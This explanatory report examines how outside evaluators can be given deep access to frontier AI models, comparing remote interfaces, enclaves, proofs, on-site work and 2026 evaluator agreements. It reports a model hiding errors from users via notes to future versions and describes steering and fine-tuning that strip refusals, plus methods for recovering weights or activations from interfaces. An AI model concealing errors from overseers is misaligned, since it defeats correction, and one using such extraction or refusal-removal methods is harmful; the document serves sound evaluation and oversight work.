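If customers can fine-tune the model, the steering result is a warning that its refusals are easy to remove, but testing the fine-tuning service directly, with its filters on, would give better evidence.

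The developer could also cause the failure by steering its deployed model to improve its answers, as some companies may do. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering vectors made from harmless data, for purposes such as tidier formatting, weakened refusals in Llama and Gemma models. Combined with adaptive attacks, the vectors raised attack success rates to as much as 99%. A developer that steers its model this way should test the steered version, because customers use that version.

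Finally, the model might stop refusing even without an attacker. Late in a long conversation, a customer of the cleaning shop could ask an innocent question that happens to weaken the refusal direction, and get dangerous advice. The steering result doesn't show how often this happens, but measurements from real conversations or a large number of realistic test conversations could.

For this model, the 91% figure is a good reason to protect the weights and restrict fine-tuning, but by itself it does little to justify withholding the model from an API that offers neither weight access nor fine-tuning. If the steering had revealed a hidden aim instead of a missing refusal, keeping the weights private would offer much less protection, because a model can act on its own aims without an attacker's help.

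| Flaw | Deployment | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful input found with the model's own gradients | Any | Direct, once testers confirm that it works through the interface |
| Hidden trigger found in the weights | Any | Direct, because anyone who knows the trigger can type it |
| Attack found on an open model | API | Uncertain until testers replay it on the closed model |
| Refusals fail only under steering | API without fine-tuning | Weak evidence that a customer could cause the same failure |
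| Refusals fail only under steering | API with fine-tuning | A strong warning, to be checked against the service's filters |
| Refusals fail only under steering | Published or stolen weights | Direct |
| Steering for another purpose weakens refusals | API with that steering switched on | Direct |
| Dangerous ability appears after tampering | API | Shows roughly how much harm a jailbreak could do, but not how easy one is to find |
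| No dangerous ability, even after thorough tampering | API | Strong reassurance about that ability |
| Hidden aim, or good behaviour only under test | Any, including use inside the company | High if the result survives the controls, since no attacker is needed |

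## Whether deep access can be given securely

Many white-box tests need activations or gradients, and a developer will only allow them if it trusts that its weights won't leak. Advocates of deeper access claim that evaluators can study a model's internals without being able to take a copy of the model. Tlaie and Farrell discuss several ways to do this, including on-site work, secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs.

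### A remote interface to the internals

The simplest arrangement adds a few operations to an API, so the evaluator never handles the weights. The evaluator sends text, a layer number and an operation, such as applying a probe or adding a steering vector. The developer's server checks that the operation is on an approved list, runs the model, checks the size and type of the result, logs the request and returns the result.

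Whether the weights are safe depends on what the server returns. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers $x$ by a table of weights $W$ to get a new list, $y=Wx$. Suppose both lists have 8,192 numbers and the interface returns both of them for every token. An evaluator who collects them for 8,192 tokens can set the inputs side by side in a table $X$ and the outputs in a table $Y$. As long as $X$ is invertible,

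$$W=YX^{-1}$$

One long transcript could be enough to recover that table of weights, apart from rounding errors, which more tokens would reduce. The same calculation works for every other step of this kind, so an interface that returned all the intermediate numbers would reveal most of the model even if nobody copied the file. Returning only the output of each whole layer is safer, because a layer includes non-linear steps that this calculation can't undo. But someone could still train an imitation of each layer on those outputs.

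A remote interface slows evaluators down only slightly. Its main drawback is that they can do only what its designers anticipated, and someone at the developer has to review each new operation. The developer can also see every prompt and probe, and evaluators have to trust the developer that the server ran the right model.

Hurel and colleagues list controls that suit this arrangement, including interfaces limited to a defined task, reviews of query patterns, session logs and credentials that expire automatically. They assign every technical control to the developer alone, and nearly all the procedural and contractual ones to the developer and evaluator jointly. Their table of controls has no row for tampering with the model, although they rate the ability to change internals as the riskiest type of access. The closest entry is fine-tuning in a sandbox, which keeps the altered copy isolated.

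### One probe and 10,000 transcripts

Suppose an evaluator wants to run a probe for evaluation awareness on 10,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in all. Assume that the model has the dimensions of Llama 3.3 70B, with 70 billion weights and 80 layers that each output 8,192 numbers per token, and that every number takes two bytes. A larger model would produce more data.

The evaluator has to send in about 400 MB of text, plus either the probe itself (about 16 KB) or labelled examples for the server to train one on. What comes out depends on the terms of access:

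| What the server returns | Calculation | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of all 80 layers for every token | 100 million × 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes | 131 TB |
| Output of one layer for every token | 100 million × 8,192 × 2 bytes | 1.6 TB |
| Output of one layer for one token per transcript | 10,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes | 164 MB |
| One probe score per token | 100 million × 2 bytes | 200 MB |
| One probe score per transcript | 10,000 × 2 bytes | 20 KB |

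A cap on outgoing data defends against theft of the weights, but it slows an evaluator's export of activations even more, because the weights take up 140 GB, less than a tenth of the size of the activations from a single layer. With a cap of 1 GB a day, stealing the weights would take 140 days, and exporting one layer's activations would take about four and a half years. If the developer raised the cap so that the export took a week, a thief could take the weights in about 14 hours. The probe scores fit easily under the original cap.

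The volume of data an evaluator receives is a poor guide to how much it reveals about the model. One activation per transcript takes up less space than one score per token, but the evaluator can immediately read the model's hidden size from it.

An evaluator with enough scores can also reconstruct activations. If the evaluator chose a probe's direction $w$ and constant $b$, they can calculate $w\cdot h$ from the score, where $h$ is the activation. If $h$ has 8,192 entries, running 8,192 independent probes on the same token gives enough equations to solve for all of them. The developer can prevent this by limiting the number of probes on each text and rounding the scores. It can also train the probe on the evaluator's examples and keep $w$ secret.

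An evaluator who gets only scores can still check whether the probe is just detecting the word "test" by sending control transcripts that use the word in ordinary contexts. Searching for concepts that nobody has named yet is harder, because methods such as sparse autoencoders need the activations themselves. The developer would have to run those methods on its side of the boundary.

### Secure enclaves

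A secure enclave is a protected environment on a chip that keeps even the machine's operator from reading what runs inside. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how two parties can use one to keep secrets from each other.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip and publishes certificates that authenticate the signing key the chip derives from them. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory. It also signs a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the loaded software. The developer and the evaluator each compare this hash with the one they expect. They then upload the weights and the test material over encrypted connections and approve each other's code. The enclave runs the code, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

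Either side may also want to hide parts of its code. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose allowing this as long as the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for secure access, ran a trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used GPT-2, a public model, and five rows of a biology dataset. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, of which the computation itself took only 71 seconds. Fifty experiments at that pace would take over 23 hours, so approval could become a serious burden for red teamers, who change their approach as they learn. The evaluator could also see the model's whole architecture, which most developers of closed models would not accept.

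In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets on both sides (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

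The protection was weaker than the design is meant to provide. Google's model depended on proprietary code that the team found too difficult to replace, so nobody could inspect or approve all of it, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check that its fingerprint matched. The scheme depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding, but here the cloud provider was also the developer, and its own services helped verify the enclave.

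These gaps mostly affected the evaluators' secrets. Google's weights stayed on Google's cloud, so the pilot is only weak evidence that a developer would put its weights in an enclave on someone else's machines. Developers have good reason to be reluctant to do so, because an evaluator who hosted the enclave might be able to tamper with the hardware. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that enclave designs have moved towards very low overhead, even when this makes them less resistant to physical attacks.

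The Google pilot also involved only prompts and answers, but a separate test shows that enclaves can support work on a model's internals. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how the Brussels think tank Pour Demain read activations from GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights. Pour Demain used eight chips and UK AISI's interpretability software. McCann-Sayles and Verma work at Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform, so they have an interest in a good result.

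The enclave slowed the interpretability work by about 33%, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use of a model. A graphics chip normally replays a recorded sequence of operations, but the interpretability software has to turn this off to copy out the activations. The main processor then sends each instruction separately, and the enclave's encryption slows that traffic.

The percentage understates the total slowdown because it leaves out the delay from the interpretability software. In another configuration, a task that normally took 0.45 seconds took 1.57 seconds with the software and 2.17 seconds with both the software and the enclave, nearly five times as long. Most of that delay came from the software rather than the enclave, and McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest changes to the software that could reduce it.

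No published pilot appears to have let outsiders study the internals of a closed frontier model in an enclave. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single chip with 80 GB of memory. A model with a trillion two-byte weights would need at least 25 such chips just to store them. The 2024 team warned that the timing of communication between chips could reveal proprietary details, which makes a large cluster harder to secure than one chip.

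A perfect enclave would guarantee that only approved code ran, but that code could still reveal the weights if it returned both $x$ and $y$. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* therefore proposes combining an enclave with a standard interface to the model's internals and controls on the results that leave the enclave.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can show, without relying on a special chip, that a developer ran the agreed computation. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string that binds it to a particular set of weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on an agreed input and produces a proof that the committed weights give the stated result. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights to the evaluator.

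Checking a calculation can take far less work than repeating it. Suppose someone claims that $C=AB$, where each table has $n$ rows and $n$ columns. Multiplying $A$ by $B$ in the ordinary way takes about $n^3$ multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random list of numbers $r$ and test whether

$$A(Br)=Cr$$

which takes about $3n^2$. For $n=8{,}192$, this is about 2,700 times less work, and a wrong answer would almost never pass if the checker draws $r$ from a large enough range. Zero-knowledge systems use related methods on numbers the checker can't see.

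Producing the proof, however, takes the developer extra work. Running the 70-billion-weight model on all the transcripts takes about 7 billion billion multiplications, and the proof has to cover them all. If proving took 1,000 times as long as running the model, a one-hour job would take six weeks. Charnock and colleagues count zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves among privacy-preserving tools, and say these tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before developers can use them reliably at scale.

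Proofs also don't let an evaluator explore, because the two sides have to specify the computation in advance. That specification may reveal parts of the architecture. A proof does let the evaluator verify that the probe scores came from the committed model and the agreed probe, without having to trust the developer. It can't show that the probe detects evaluation awareness. It also can't show that customers get the same model, unless the developer produces proofs for the answers customers receive too.

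### Working on the developer's premises

The developer can also bring evaluators to the model, as in the embedded pilots of 2026. It screens them, has them sign confidentiality agreements and gives them company computers and temporary accounts. They work where outside devices can't connect to the network, with an escort if necessary. The developer logs what they do, reviews any files they want to take away and closes their accounts when the test ends. Charnock and colleagues say that other industries routinely use measures such as escorts, personnel screening and on-site document rooms.

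This arrangement suits red teaming much better than an enclave does. It can permit almost any operation, including training with a custom loss and using the developer's own interpretability tools. It doesn't slow the model with encryption, and evaluators can change their plans during the day without getting each new piece of code approved.

On-site access protects the weights well, because evaluators can't memorise 140 GB of them. But evaluators could still leave with know-how that a remote interface would have hidden. The host could also see their test questions and methods on its own machines.

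The main burden is on the people involved. Evaluators have to travel or relocate, and employees have to supervise them and answer their questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing this work with a dedicated liaison and standard terms.

### Who bears the loss

Charnock and colleagues, like Casper and colleagues before them, think that developers can probably manage the risks. They rely partly on experience in other industries, which is reasonable evidence about screening visitors and controlling documents. It is weaker evidence about protecting model weights, because a developer can't undo their theft.

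Their claim is strongest for narrow requests. An evaluator who receives 20 KB of probe scores can't reconstruct the model from them, and a developer could provide those scores today without an enclave or a proof. Letting evaluators run their own code on raw activations from a closed frontier model requires much stronger safeguards. On-site work is currently the most practical option for this, but it does little to protect the developer's know-how.

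The developer has good reason to want more certainty than "probably", since it would bear the commercial loss from a theft. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and losing a competitive lead could cost far more. If a theft would cost $5 billion and admitting an evaluator added a 1 in 1,000 chance of one, the expected loss would be $5 million, roughly ten times the price of a basic audit. If a scores-only interface added a one in a million chance, the expected loss would be $5,000. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a developer might reasonably agree to provide the interface and refuse to admit the evaluator.

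A thief could use the model to harm other people, which is a reason for more caution than the developer's own losses would justify. But a dangerous flaw that evaluators missed because they lacked access would also harm other people, and a developer that considers only its own losses will give that risk too little weight.

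## What evaluators have been given and what the rules require

Developers have mostly set access through private agreements with individual evaluators. The terms became much more generous between 2023 and 2026. The latest agreements go into more detail about what evaluators may publish and whom they may talk to than about how much of the model's internals they can see.

### From informal tests to reviews of evidence

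ARC, the research group that METR grew out of, tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. According to a statement from that time, repeated in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, ARC would need to test and fine-tune the final version before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky capabilities. The post also describes early arrangements in which companies gave METR some non-public access and free computing credits but made no formal commitments.

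OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. By GPT-5, the topics included deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. METR lists 15 evaluations of particular models or groups of models between March 2023 and September 2026, and did 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three were of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish weights, so METR didn't need the developers to grant it access.

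Evaluators often had little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In October 2025 METR also began publishing reviews of the companies' own evidence. It reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss and Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. When METR (2026) reviewed a later version, about Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it the unredacted text, and METR also assessed the redactions. This kind of access lets an outsider check whether the published argument omits something important, and it doesn't require activations or weights.

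### METR's pilot with four companies

For a pilot covering 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning traces. They also told METR what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was. The pilot assessed each company rather than a single model before its launch, so METR could repeat it periodically.

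For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval.

The companies kept two important protections. Any of them could leave the pilot silently any time before it approved the release of its information. Four stayed, and readers can't tell whether any others joined and left. The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned that they had done so only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

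METR openly acknowledges how much its need for good relations with the companies affected the report. It contested few redactions and dropped some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so the report would be little help to a customer who wanted to know which of the four was safest.

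### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. A Reuters story carried by NDTV describes this access as roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can dispute them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, Anthropic is encouraging employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The company compares the arrangement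 to regulators stationing permanent inspectors inside the largest banks.

Evaluators fall into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR, the only evaluator in the highest tier, also has employee-like access, and its publication rights are similar to those in the middle tier.

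SecureBio, the non-profit that helped test gpt-oss, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after which Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic is working out an arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, that would cover model evaluations and adversarial testing. It was also in talks with Hugging Face.

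A company that starts new evaluators on narrow work can learn whether they keep secrets and understand its systems, but also whether they write reports it likes. The company decides who moves on to broader work, so SecureBio has a reason to be agreeable while Anthropic can block its report.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during models' training or internal use. OpenAI promised access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, but each assessor gets only what OpenAI has agreed to provide for that assessor's task.

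Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine four claims, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026): that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Training is worth examining because OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving notes that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

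According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will be able to read relevant code and datasets, see the results of reinforcement learning runs with their rewards and available reasoning traces, and query checkpoints from partway through training. This should let Apollo look for the point at which a behaviour appeared and check whether training had rewarded it, which a tester who saw only the finished model would have to guess.

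OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Outsiders will find it hard to check why OpenAI withheld something, since the same document could contain both a trade secret and an embarrassing result.

METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints and read both transcripts from the run and the monitoring records. Within those limits, METR sets its own priorities. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would examine the company's monitors. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI admitted in a footnote that the alignment work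 would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that outside researchers should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

Goodfire will use its interpretability software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models and to help monitor and debug training. It is the only one of the four whose stated assignment centres on model internals. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. Goodfire could make the models safer without giving the public an independent judgement of them.

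Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has published the most detailed terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will see raw reasoning traces, selected alignment tests and a large number of old transcripts, and can run some of its own tests. The pilot will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

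OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and a workspace, but Transluce accepts no payment. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publicly report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

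The biggest restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. If it found that an unreleased model lies to its testers and a released one doesn't, its public report could include only the reassuring finding. OpenAI has agreed that the committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, but the public would have to trust the committee to act on them.

### The terms compared

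These are the main terms for the three evaluators whose arrangements are best documented:

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | Six weeks |
| Models and systems | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected released and unreleased models, with training checkpoints | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only |
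| Traces and internals | Model architecture off limits | Available traces from training runs; no mention of activations | Raw traces; no mention of activations |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Approved employees; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others | Approved researchers |
| What the company can keep out of a report | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
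| Disclosing the limits | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions | Transluce can report refused requests and their effect |

Apollo has an extra restriction on publishing what it learns in conversation. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the monitoring records. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions. This protects OpenAI against gossip, but it also lets the company keep a true statement out of the report if no other evidence survives.

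Evaluators' right to disclose limits on their access matters a lot in all three arrangements. A reader who knows that Transluce asked for a set of transcripts and didn't get them can give less weight to a clean result. In METR's spring pilot, by contrast, a company could have refused everything and withdrawn without readers learning that it had taken part.

### Why the tiers don't match the colours

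Anthropic's tiers rank evaluators by how much the company tells them and who controls publication, while the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box describe increasing technical access to the model. An evaluator could have white-box access, including the model's gradients, and still be in Anthropic's lowest tier because they need permission to publish. A red teamer who buys an ordinary API account has black-box access and no tier, but doesn't need to send Anthropic a draft.

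Even the top tier isn't clearly white-box. Anthropic excludes model architecture, but a single full activation reveals the model's hidden size, which is part of the architecture. If Anthropic applies the exclusion strictly, METR can't have raw activations, though it could still use a tool that returned only probe scores. The term "employee-like" doesn't settle whether METR can read activations, because many employees of an AI company never need to look inside a model.

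OpenAI's arrangements are just as hard to classify. Transluce gets raw reasoning traces, which Charnock and colleagues put in their lowest access level, and internal test material, which fits their higher levels. Goodfire has the clearest claim to white-box access, but that access is for a task whose results go mainly to OpenAI. Apollo can query checkpoints and inspect training rewards, which would help it find the cause of unwanted behavior even without seeing the model's activations.

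A single label for each evaluator would hide these differences. Readers could better judge how far to trust a finding if they had a list of the permissions the evaluator used, the requests the company refused, and the results the evaluator couldn't publish.

### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. Many safety researchers think the November terms fall far short of that, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio.

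Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. An evaluator can request a document only if it suspects the document exists, and Von Arx said that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

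Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the company is giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let the company decide so much of what the assessors examine. It discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Mowshowitz is glad that credible evaluators are doing valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow, but says this doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord of September and didn't mention the stronger pledge.

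The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept the pledge so far. The best evidence comes from Transluce, which says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, even though it has good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. But Transluce also calls the pilot a first step, and says that it and OpenAI intend to follow it with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. If that happens, the November terms will look more like a slow start on the pledge than a retreat from it.

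Broad access wouldn't necessarily produce better findings than these assignments. METR may learn more from the transcripts of OpenAI's largest training run than it would from an office badge and a Slack account. A fixed scope, though, works best when everyone already knows where the problem is. Transluce and Apollo both chose to study things that OpenAI might plausibly have got wrong, but neither can ask a team outside its assignment what is worrying them.

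### The dismissals and what staff may say

Evaluators who depend on employees for information need those employees to know what they are allowed to share. OpenAI made those limits much less clear when it dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Balesni and Wang around the start of October 2026.

Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood during their investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

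Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), another NPR story, Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had been given the access for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

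OpenAI says it fired the three for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also refers to, but hasn't described, a "significant breach of trust" that their public letter doesn't mention. The company says it is very forgiving of mistakes made in good faith.

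The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Mowshowitz is plainly sceptical of OpenAI, but he acknowledges in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that it may have good legal or ethical reasons for keeping the details private. The researchers can describe what OpenAI told them, but they can't rule out evidence that it didn't show them. METR declined to comment.

The effect on other employees depends less on whether the accusations are true than on whether employees can tell what would get them fired. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for handing over a secret design, an engineer could avoid being fired for the same reason by keeping designs secret. If it dismissed him for being too helpful to METR, it would be safest to tell evaluators as little as possible. An engineer who reads both accounts can't know which of these precautions to take.

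The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, to embed evaluators as promised, and to keep its models' reasoning monitorable. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. The next month it signed agreements with four assessors, which addresses the fear that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR.

The November terms also partly address conversations. An employee on Apollo's approved list has a recognised reason to talk to Apollo, which is safer than relying on an unwritten custom. But the list could make other employees more reluctant to talk. If one of them contacts the assessors with a concern, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before discussing it in any depth, which is unlikely to reassure someone who is afraid of the company. METR's October proposal that developers allow private interviews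 with staff would suit such a person much better.

### What the rules ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to setting a standard for how deep evaluators' access should be. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.4 covers evaluation teams' resources, and Appendix 3.5 covers independent external evaluators.

According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models, information and time. This can mean current best practice, the state of the art, or a more innovative process. The Code mentions some methods that might be enough, but doesn't say when each is necessary. On their three-level scale, best practice would mean black-box access, the state of the art would mean grey-box access, and more innovative processes would mean white-box access. This mapping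 is their interpretation, and a developer could sign the Code without accepting it.

They would reserve the deepest level of access mainly for step changes in capability, release decisions that depend on the evaluation, and models that evaluators can study through privacy-preserving tools. They also expect the standards to change over time. That matters for the arrangements of autumn 2026, because a standard based on what good developers do becomes stricter as those developers do more. If embedded teams become common, a company that offers evaluators a week of API access will find it harder to describe that as state of the art.

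Under Article 92 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model without an invitation from the company, either to check compliance when the information it has is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code. The article doesn't list activations or gradients, but that phrase seems broad enough to cover them. Experts the Commission appoints would also have less reason than METR to worry about whether the company will invite them back.

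California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, works mainly through disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't set a minimum level of access for evaluators, so a company that gave them only an API account could comply by disclosing that. METR's January 2026 guide for laboratory staff, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, summarises SB 53, the EU Code, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315.

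The White House Accord includes independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures, but the one-page text doesn't specify how to carry it out. Some experts told Reuters in October 2026 that, without agreed standards and legislation for independent reviews, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

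Evaluators have started to write their own standards. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires enough technical access to assess whatever characteristics the evaluator is studying. This is more sensible than demanding weights for every test, but people can still disagree about how much access is enough. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot. In September more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter from evaluators that called for independent control of findings, broad access to laboratories and protection from retaliation. No company has to accept those conditions, and an evaluator that insists on all of them can lose the work to one that asks for less.
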